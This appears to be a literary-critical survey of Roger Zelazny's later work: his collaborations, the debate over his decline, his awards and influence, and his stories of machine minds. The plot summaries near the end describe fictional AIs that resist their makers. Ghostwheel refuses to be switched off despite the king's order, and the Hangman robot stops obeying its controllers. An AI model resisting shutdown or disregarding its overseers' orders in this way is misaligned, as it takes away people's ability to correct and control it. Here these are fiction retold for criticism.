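New Mexico took some time to appear in Zelazny's fiction. *Bridge of Ashes* (1976), among the first novels he wrote there, is about political violence in defence of the Earth. He could hardly have written *Eye of Cat* (1982) anywhere else. Its hero, William Blackhorse Singer, is a Navajo tracker who used to capture alien creatures for a zoo. When he needs help against an alien assassin, he turns to one of his captives, a telepathic shape-shifter called Cat, which asks for his life in return. They agree that Cat will hunt him, and Singer flees to the land where he grew up.

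Zelazny read Navajo history for *Eye of Cat*, but he had also lived near the Navajo for years, whereas he had only books to go on for *Lord of Light*. He told an interviewer that *Eye of Cat* took more research than his "straight adventure books" and let him use every trick he had. Cox considers Singer his "most emotionally mature protagonist". Reviewers at the time were divided, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction still calls the novel no more than "a proficient sf thriller". Cox's view is more convincing, because Singer has cut himself off from his past and has to go back into it to survive, while the usual Zelazny hero has outlived his past and jokes about it.

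### Collaborators, and Jack the Ripper's dog

From 1980 until his death Zelazny published twenty-three books, and by Cox's count only two were adult novels that he wrote alone and outside any series. Many of the rest were collaborations. He had first collaborated on *Deus Irae* (1976), which Philip K. Dick was stuck on. Zelazny wrote a few chapters, which unblocked Dick, and they took turns until it was finished. Fred Saberhagen proposed *Coils* (1982) outside the giraffe house at a zoo. Zelazny found that he could write a chapter from a Saberhagen outline very quickly.

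Zelazny wrote three comic fantasies with Robert Sheckley. Zinos-Amaro wishes that Cox had explained whose idea they were and whether money was the only motive. Zelazny had more or less answered this in the Phlogiston interview, where he said that he had always liked Sheckley's humour, but that their agent suggested the partnership and told them he could get "a pretty good contract". Accounts of how the two men wrote the books conflict. Zelazny said that he outlined them, let Sheckley draft them and then rewrote the drafts. Lapine says that Sheckley rewrote Zelazny's finished prose and made it worse.

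Zelazny finished *Psychoshop*, which Alfred Bester had left incomplete at his death, out of love, knowing he could earn more writing something else. Bester's manuscript ran to ninety-two pages, four of them missing, and stopped in the middle of a sentence. Zelazny completed the sentence and kept going. He used the text before and after the gap to work out what must have happened in the missing pages. Kovacs, who knows the fiction well, finds all of Zelazny's collaborative novels unsatisfying because they contain only parts of his style.

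Zelazny wrote *A Night in the Lonesome October* (1993) alone. It grew from the idea that a dog loves any owner who is kind to it, so even Jack the Ripper would look good if his dog told the story. Zelazny mentioned this to the cartoonist Gahan Wilson, who illustrated the book. The dog, Snuff, narrates an introduction and then one chapter for each day of October, as characters from Victorian horror gather near London with their animals for a ritual on Halloween. Some want to open a gate to H. P. Lovecraft's monstrous gods and others want to keep it shut, and for most of the month nobody is sure who is on which side. The animals trade information politely and somewhat warily while their owners dig up graves. The book received few reviews. Martin has called it Zelazny's "last great novel", and Gaiman thought Zelazny "got his joy back" around this time.

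Zelazny was already ill when he gave the Phlogiston interview and had told almost no one. In *In Memoriam Roger Zelazny*, Martin (1995) remembers a party where the guests gathered one by one to hear him read and sing, and only Jane Lindskold, the writer he lived with, knew he had cancer. He died in Santa Fe on 14 June 1995, aged fifty-eight. Lindskold had first written to him as a fan and later published a study of his work. She completed two of his novels, *Donnerjack* (1997) and *Lord Demon* (1999). He had invented some of their characters for role-playing games with Martin and others.

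### The argument about decline

Soon after the news of Zelazny's death, somebody posted online that at least he would not be writing any more bad books. In *This Immortal*, an obituary for the British Science Fiction Association's journal, tamaranth (1995) thought this tactless but noticed that most obituarists were avoiding his recent work. Pringle (1995), in *Obituary*, placed Zelazny's "moment" in the mid-1960s. The complaint dated back at least to 1974, when Sidney Coleman wrote in a review of *To Die in Italbar* that readers had once had something unique and were left with "only a superior writer of preposterous adventures".

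John Clute makes the fullest case for a decline in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. He considers the later work competent or better, and thinks it would not look like an anticlimax if the first years had been less brilliant. Clute suspects that Zelazny had said what he most needed to say while he was young, and became a superbly intelligent writer who "did not desperately need to utter another word". As evidence he points to *The Best of Roger Zelazny* (2023), which reprints nothing first published after 1986. This is some evidence about Zelazny's last nine years, but it is weak evidence of a decline that supposedly began around 1970, since it leaves sixteen years in which he was still writing stories worth choosing.

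The six-volume *Collected Stories* (2009), which Kovacs co-edited, argues in its essays and introductions that Zelazny's short fiction changed after the 1960s without getting worse. Clute reports this argument fairly but is not persuaded. Cox accepts the usual story of decline in outline but calls it incomplete. He sees a writer pulled all his life between literary ambition and professional habits, whose heroes move gradually "from blowing the system up to living within it". He too regrets how often "market awareness" won. The review *Roger Zelazny by F. Brett Cox* says, with some justification, that this barely alters the verdict Cox set out to correct. Zelazny told Johnson in an interview that he thought his later characters were fuller, his prose was cleaner and his experiments worked more often.

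His prizes give a partial check:

| Work | First published | Hugo | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He Who Shapes" | 1965 | | Novella (tie) |
| "The Doors of His Face, the Lamps of His Mouth" | 1965 | | Novelette |
| "...And Call Me Conrad" | 1965 | Novel, 1966 (tie) | |
| *Lord of Light* | 1967 | Novel, 1968 | |
| "Home Is the Hangman" | 1975 | Novella, 1976 | Novella |
| "Unicorn Variation" | 1981 | Novelette, 1982 | |
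| "24 Views of Mt. Fuji, by Hokusai" | 1985 | Novella, 1986 | |
| "Permafrost" | 1986 | Novelette, 1987 | |

Zelazny won four of his six Hugos after he left the government, all for novelettes and novellas. Only three of his later novels were finalists for a major award. He had published about sixty shorter works by 1968, none of which had won a Hugo. He published about thirty more between 1980 and 1995, and three of them won, including "Unicorn Variation", in which a man plays chess against a unicorn for the future of the human race.

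Four Hugos are difficult to reconcile with a general decline. Zelazny's work declined mostly in the novels, the form he had turned to for a living. He still did prize-winning work at the lengths he told Johnson were ideal, with enough room for character and no padding. The awards don't show that the later stories are better, though. The voters who passed over "A Rose for Ecclesiastes" were wrong, and some of those in the 1980s may have been voting for an old favourite. His fellow writers gave him only one Nebula after 1965.

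### Influence, and a series nobody has made

Later writers took a good deal from Zelazny. Zinos-Amaro lists Martin, Gaiman, Jo Walton, Max Gladstone, Elizabeth Bear and others, and Kovacs adds Charles Stross. Lapine thinks Gaiman owes Zelazny a great deal in theme but little in style, which seems right, since Gaiman writes about gods who have to get by in the modern world. Kovacs also notices a smaller resemblance between the guard in Amber's dungeon, who is writing the book that Corwin is living in, and Destiny in Gaiman's comic *The Sandman*, who reads a book that contains everything that happens to everybody.

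Amber once had its own conventions, but Kovacs told Ward in 2018 that the series' influence seemed to be fading without new books. In June 2026 the writers' association gave Zelazny its Infinity Award, which honours writers who have died. The association's president, Kate Ristau, credited him with shaping how writers think about multiverses (SFWA, 2026).

The only screen adaptations of Zelazny's work are *Damnation Alley* and one *Twilight Zone* episode. Robert Kirkman, who created *The Walking Dead*, announced an Amber television series in 2016. Stephen Colbert's production company joined the project in January 2023, and Shelf Awareness' *TV* (2023) reported that the producers would begin looking for a writer. Gizmodo noted that they had no director, network or date. The producers do not appear to have announced anything since, and as of December 2026 nobody has filmed Amber.

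## The stories of machine minds, from "For a Breath I Tarry" to "Permafrost"

Zelazny wrote about robots from the beginning of his career. A robot narrates "Passion Play", and a funnier robot story, "The Stainless Steel Leech", soon followed in the April 1963 issue of *Amazing* under the pseudonym Harrison Denmark. Its narrator is a faulty robot that survives by draining power from other robots. It hides in a graveyard with the last vampire, who has nobody left to bite because humans have died out. The other robots are afraid to follow it there at night because their makers built them to revere human beings, and that reverence extends to the dead.

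Three years later Zelazny took that idea seriously in *For a Breath I Tarry*, which *New Worlds* printed in March 1966. An anthology reprinted the story in 1967, and it was a Hugo finalist that year. Johnson reports in *Roger Zelazny Interview* that it and *Lord of Light* were Zelazny's favorites among his works, or the ones he thought most representative of his writing.

### A bargain at the North Pole

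Before human beings wiped themselves out, they put a machine called Solcom in orbit to rebuild the world and another, Divcom, deep underground to take over if war damaged Solcom. A stray missile hit Solcom and Divcom switched on, but Solcom then repaired itself. They have argued for thousands of years over whether any damage transfers command, as Divcom maintains, or only irreparable damage, as Solcom maintains. Meanwhile, each builds cities and bridges that no one uses and destroys the other's.

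Solcom's finest machine is Frost, a silver-blue cube forty feet on a side who runs the northern hemisphere from the Pole. Solcom built him while temporarily deranged by a solar flare, and doesn't quite know what it made. The work takes Frost a few hours a day, but he has a compulsion to run at full capacity, so he has taken up Man as a hobby. In a century of digging he finds seventeen buttons, nine old coins and half a toilet seat, among other things.

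Divcom sends a small machine called Mordel to tempt Frost with the whole surviving Library of Man and a tour of the places people loved. In return, Frost must serve Divcom underground for as long as he functions. Frost refuses to set a date for his service to begin. He says that with enough data he could become a man, and that he will serve Divcom only if he admits that it cannot be done. Mordel objects that Frost might fail and never admit it. Frost answers that he cannot stop himself from reasoning, so he will know when he has failed, and Mordel may inspect him every fifty years to see whether he has reached that conclusion.

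The story borrows openly from the Book of Job. Solcom asks Divcom whether it knows "my servant Frost", much as God asks Satan about Job, and Divcom's robots go "to and fro in the Earth", as Satan does in the same chapter. Kovacs, interviewed in Ward, names *Faust* as one of the works that influenced Zelazny. The terms of Frost's bargain are close to those in Goethe's version, in which the Devil wins if Faust ever asks a passing moment to stay, because in both the victim loses only through his own words. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *For a Breath I Tarry*, on a website about robots in fiction, adds Genesis and the last temptation of Christ to the story's sources. The Genesis parallel is clear, since Frost carves his first statue in six days and looks at it on the seventh. The last temptation fits less well, because Frost gives in and the story rewards him for it.

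### Cold, sunsets and art

Mordel uses a piece of ice to argue against Frost. Frost can state its composition, dimensions, weight and temperature. A man could not do that by looking at it, but he would know that it was cold. Frost replies that he would know cold too if he knew the temperature below which people call things cold. Mordel says that this would only give Frost another measurement, because cold is a sensation that depends on having a human body. Sensations gave people feelings, he says, and these led to further feelings, until their state of mind was far removed from its original cause. "There is no formula for a feeling," Mordel tells him. Frost insists that anything that exists is knowable.

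Philosophers have since argued over a similar case, which Frank Jackson introduced in 1982. He imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, and asked whether she learns anything when she first sees red. The machine in Zelazny's story, like Mary, knows the facts without having had the experience, and it is determined to have it.

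Frost reads every surviving book, which takes a little over a century. He then builds himself eyes, ears, a nose and a sense of taste, and flies Mordel to California to look at a sunset. He finds it "like a sunrise, in reverse". He rebuilds the senses with partly organic materials and tries again at the Grand Canyon and Niagara Falls. He visits a sealed gallery in the last human city, in the Andes, where he records the dimensions of the statues and the pigments in the paintings and finds nothing else.

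Next he tries making art, because he has read that it produces feelings in the artist. His first statue, an old woman covering her face in horror, is an excellent copy of one in the gallery, and Mordel tells him that a work is art only the first time. His second is a plain stone cube, a self-portrait. He then paints a lake and some trees, with the colours and scale altered at random. Mordel cannot tell whether this is art, so he reasons from what human artists said about themselves. He concludes that they picked out things that mattered to the human condition, which only someone who had lived in that condition could recognise. Frost felt nothing while he painted, and the work was no different to him from designing a machine. Divcom spends nearly a century evaluating the picture and rules against it.

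Every experiment so far has supported Mordel, who said that more data would not help Frost, since better sensors only give him more data. Frost accepts Mordel's premise that feelings depend on a human body, but concludes that he needs one. He searches under the polar ice until he finds seventeen frozen corpses, revives a few of their cells, and grows bodies with blank brains in a laboratory in South Carolina.

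### Five minutes in a body

Frost plans to copy the pattern of his awareness into one of these bodies for five minutes, then return to his own circuits to evaluate the result. Divcom's forces gather outside to collect him when he fails, and Solcom's army gathers to stop them. Solcom forbids the experiment because it disrupts the plan for rebuilding the Earth. Frost asks what the plan is for. Solcom can answer only that Man ordered it, and Frost asks what good a house is with no one to live in it. He adds that the transfer has begun, so anyone who destroys him now will be murdering a man.

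The man on the table screams, falls off, curls up and cries. Mordel asks for his orders, and he manages to say "I – fear!" After five minutes Frost is back in his cube and tells everyone that he has failed. There was too much light and noise, and nothing he could measure. He says that nothing matters, including the rebuilding, the Earth and himself.

Divcom claims Frost at once, because by admitting failure he has lost the bargain. But Solcom points out that only a man can know fear, and the Beta-Machine, Frost's counterpart at the South Pole, asks whether anything but a man can know despair. If Frost had really failed, he would have reported it as calmly as he reported the sunset. He can despair of becoming human only because he has become human, so his confession of failure is the best evidence that he succeeded.

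This is a fairly loose test of humanity, since a frightened dog would pass the first half. Zelazny adds a second test, which he set up much earlier in the story. A machine called the Ore-Crusher roams the Earth carrying the bones of the last man, whom it killed because its hammer lagged behind its decision to stop. Solcom condemned it to tell the story to every machine it met, and because it carries human bones, every machine has to stop and listen. It comes into the laboratory and starts telling the story again. Frost shouts at it to go away and crush ore, and after its usual lag it empties out the bones and goes.

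The machines must therefore treat Frost as a man, but they don't obey him at first. He orders them not to put him back in the body. Beta argues that if he is a man, they must protect his life and keep it in the body. This duty overrides his order, as it does in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Frost asks whether they have no pity. Mordel, who is working the controls, says he knows only measurement and duty.

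Mordel is right about a good deal. Frost cannot feel anything until he has a body, and once he has learned to live in one, he no longer knows measurement as he used to. But Frost despairs after he returns to his old circuits, where he should feel nothing if Mordel's theory is correct. Either a feeling can outlast the body that produced it, or Frost was never quite the machine Mordel took him for. The flare in the opening paragraphs allows the second reading.

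After six months the two great machines ask Frost which of them is the rightful ruler. He laughs, says that both are right and both wrong, and gives them a hemisphere each. Then he calls Beta and recites the A. E. Housman poem that gives the story its title. Its speaker is made of stuff the wind has blown together from far away. He will stay for a breath before the stuff scatters again, and he asks the listener to take his hand. The description suits a man grown from scraps of other people. Frost could not say why the lines rhymed when Mordel first brought him the book, but now he uses the poem to tell Beta that he is lonely. She replies that she has no hands, and he offers to give her a pair.

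In *Artificial Intelligence in Science Fiction and the Spirit of the 1960s*, a thesis from Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, Pamakho (2013) sorts many of the decade's thinking machines into monsters, messiahs and second-class citizens. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is one of the monsters. Frost is a messiah because he brings humanity back.

### "Home Is the Hangman"

Nine years later, in November 1975, *Analog* published "Home Is the Hangman", Zelazny's story about a machine that people take for a monster. It is the last of three novellas about a nameless investigator who helped build a worldwide data bank of personal records and destroyed his own before anyone entered them. He can take on any identity he likes, and in this story he calls himself John Donne.

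The Hangman is a humanoid robot that NASA sent to explore the outer planets. It began as a telefactor, a remote-controlled machine that operators work as if it were their own body, but it also had a brain that could learn. Four people trained it by taking turns operating it. In space it gradually stopped obeying orders and then vanished. Twenty years after the training, its landing craft turns up in the Gulf of Mexico, and somebody kills one of the four, Manny Burns, in New Orleans. Another of the four, Jesse Brockden, is now a dying senator. He believes that the robot is coming up the Mississippi to kill them all, but he won't explain why.

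The investigator visits the other two. Leila Thackery, a psychiatrist in St. Louis, thinks the idea absurd. In a passage that *Roger Zelazny Book Review* quotes, she summarizes it as Oedipus and Electra in one being, out to destroy the parents who gave it its anxieties, and complains that even Freud had no name for that. The investigator suggests a "Hermacis complex", after Hermaphroditus and the nymph who merged with him, since the robot has four parents to resent. The joke describes the machine quite accurately, as its four trainers have strongly influenced its psychology without fully determining it. The blog From the Heart of Europe considers this the story's best idea.

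David Fentris, an engineer in Memphis, has become religious and expects the robot to come for him. He thinks the four committed a sin of pride, because only God can create and people just rearrange what already exists. The investigator replies that if God made man in his own image, building a mind might be a way of living up to that image. He also asks whether the Hangman would be guilty of the same sin if it built another Hangman. Fentris tells him not to be "cute and Jesuitical". Neither man wins the argument, and the investigator recalls a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that intelligent machines would be as stubborn and fallible about such questions as people.

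The four have been hiding a death. One night during the training, they took the Hangman out for a prank, and it killed a guard while they were operating it. They had been teaching the machine through their own reactions, so it learned their guilt too, and it started life with a bad conscience about something other people had done with its body.

Reviewers disagree about what happens next. *Tor Double #21*, a review in the fantasy magazine Black Gate, correctly says that the investigator turns out to be wrong about the robot and has helped to cause what he hoped to prevent, but it also wrongly describes a relentless robot that "tracks down and kills his progenitors". TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues plot devices, explains the solution more exactly. The Hangman refused orders because of its operators' crime and does not want revenge. Thackery dies because she has used her patients for an illegal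 errand. When the robot reaches the hunting lodge in Wisconsin where the investigator is waiting with a gun and a control helmet, it tells him that it has come to terms with its guilt and regards that guilt as part of its share of humanity.

Guilt therefore makes the robot a person and misleads everyone who is looking for it. Brockden expects punishment because he thinks he deserves it, and the investigator builds his theory on Brockden's fear. Speculiction, a review blog, places the novella in the tradition of *Frankenstein*, which is fair if one notes that the ending differs. Mary Shelley's creature kills the people his maker loves, while the Hangman has outgrown a similar grievance. From the Heart of Europe acknowledges that the story needs two large coincidences, since the investigator reports for work only four times a year and the killings have causes of their own. The first is merely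 convenient, but the second is easier to forgive because the story is about guilty people who see a pattern where there isn't one.

Frost needs a human body to become human, while the Hangman keeps its metal body and gets its humanity from the people who trained it. Mordel's argument implies that the Hangman should feel nothing. Zelazny seems to have used whichever theory suited each story rather than holding a fixed one.

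### Ghostwheel, Kit and Andrew Aldon

In the later Amber books, Corwin's son Merlin, who has studied computers on Earth, builds a thinking machine called Ghostwheel to search the Shadow worlds for information. He means it as a surprise for the king of Amber, but the king sees how dangerous it could be and orders him to turn it off. By then Ghostwheel has a mind of its own and doesn't want to be turned off. It goes on to help Merlin, whom it calls Dad, and has to decide whom to trust among the many people who want to use it.

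In two prize-winning stories of the 1980s, the machine mind was once a man. "24 Views of Mt. Fuji, by Hokusai" (1985) follows Mari, who is dying, as she walks to the places from which Hokusai drew the mountain. Her husband, Kit, has left his body and lives in the world's data network, where he has become something like a god, and he sends electrical creatures after her. She has come to Japan to stop him. Kovacs says in Ward that Zelazny's constant view of the mountains around Santa Fe inspired the story. It came out a year after William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the novel that made cyberpunk famous, and shares its interest in human minds inside computer networks. According to Rockwood, Zelazny wrote to Lindskold in 1989 that he had chosen a heroine in answer to the complaint that the main characters of his longer works were always men. Kit is close to the usual Zelazny hero, immortal and superhumanly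 powerful, but the reader sees him through his wife's eyes.

"Permafrost" (1986) is set on a planet whose seasons last for decades. Andrew Aldon, once a man, is now the computer that looks after a holiday resort through the long winter. Paul Plaige, a former caretaker, comes back for gems he lost in a cave-in that also buried his partner, Glenda. She has survived by merging with a living network that covers the planet, and she controls the weather. When Plaige and Glenda meet, Aldon tries to prevent a fight, and Glenda makes him and Plaige change places. Aldon leaves the planet in Plaige's body with Plaige's girlfriend. Plaige, now the computer, stays behind and uses the resort's weapons to fight Glenda, who fights back with the weather.

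At a convention in 1989, Zelazny told Krulik that he would like to write about a robot turning into a human being and a human being turning into a robot, who pass each other on the way. He suggested a jukebox and a pop singer as the pair. He had already written a very similar story in "Permafrost", except that Aldon and Plaige change places all at once, while he imagined the new pair changing by stages.

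### How central, and how worried

*Robotics Through Science Fiction* says that Zelazny rarely explored robots. Cox, as Rockwood summarizes him, finds computers, artificial intelligence and virtual landscapes in many Zelazny stories from before 1985, and gives "He Who Shapes" and *Lord of Light* as examples. The two views are compatible, because Cox counts much more than robots. Robots in the ordinary sense appear in only a few of the hundred or so stories Zelazny published. Neither of Cox's examples contains an important thinking machine. In "He Who Shapes", Render's device lets him into other people's dreams, and in *Lord of Light* the gods' machines move human minds between bodies.

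The machine minds fall between these two groups, and there are more of them than the famous titles suggest. Zelazny wrote about a homicidal car in "Devil Car" (1965) and a home computer that secretly rewrites its owner's fiction in "LOKI 7281" (1984). Three of his six Hugos went to stories with machine minds, but of these minds only the Hangman started out as a machine. Kit and Aldon belong with Sam, who also gets a new body when he needs one. Zelazny was more consistently interested in what happens to a mind when it outlives or changes its body, and a machine was one place he could put such a mind. That would explain why he named "For a Breath I Tarry" and *Lord of Light* together to Johnson, since both depend on moving a mind into a new body.

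The stories work poorly as warnings about machines that turn on their makers, though the one about the killer car comes nearest. In "For a Breath I Tarry" people end their own civilization, and the last man dies because a hammer is slow to stop. Solcom and Divcom go wrong through obedience, because after thousands of years they are still carrying out an order that no longer serves anyone. The Hangman means no harm, but the people who trained it killed a man and covered it up. In "Permafrost", Aldon tries to keep the peace, and the damage is done by two people who hate each other. Kit is dangerous, but he was a man before he was a program. Zelazny told Johnson that power was usually neutral and that what people did with it was important, which applies to most of these stories.

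In his conversations with Krulik and Johnson, Zelazny doesn't say whether he thought real machines would ever think, or whether people should fear them if they did. He had no computer in his house in 1985, though he said he knew "an awful lot" about them in theory. In 1989 he called the humanoid robot servant "pretty much passé" and said he was more interested in artificial limbs and in where the human being stops and the machine begins. He came closest to a warning in 1982, while explaining his nameless investigator to Krulik. He called the system of computer records the man had escaped "The Big Machine", and said that once it, or anyone else, knew everything about you, you became easier to predict and so to control. The data bank in those stories stores what people put into it but doesn't think, and the investigator can be anyone he likes because everybody else believes its records.
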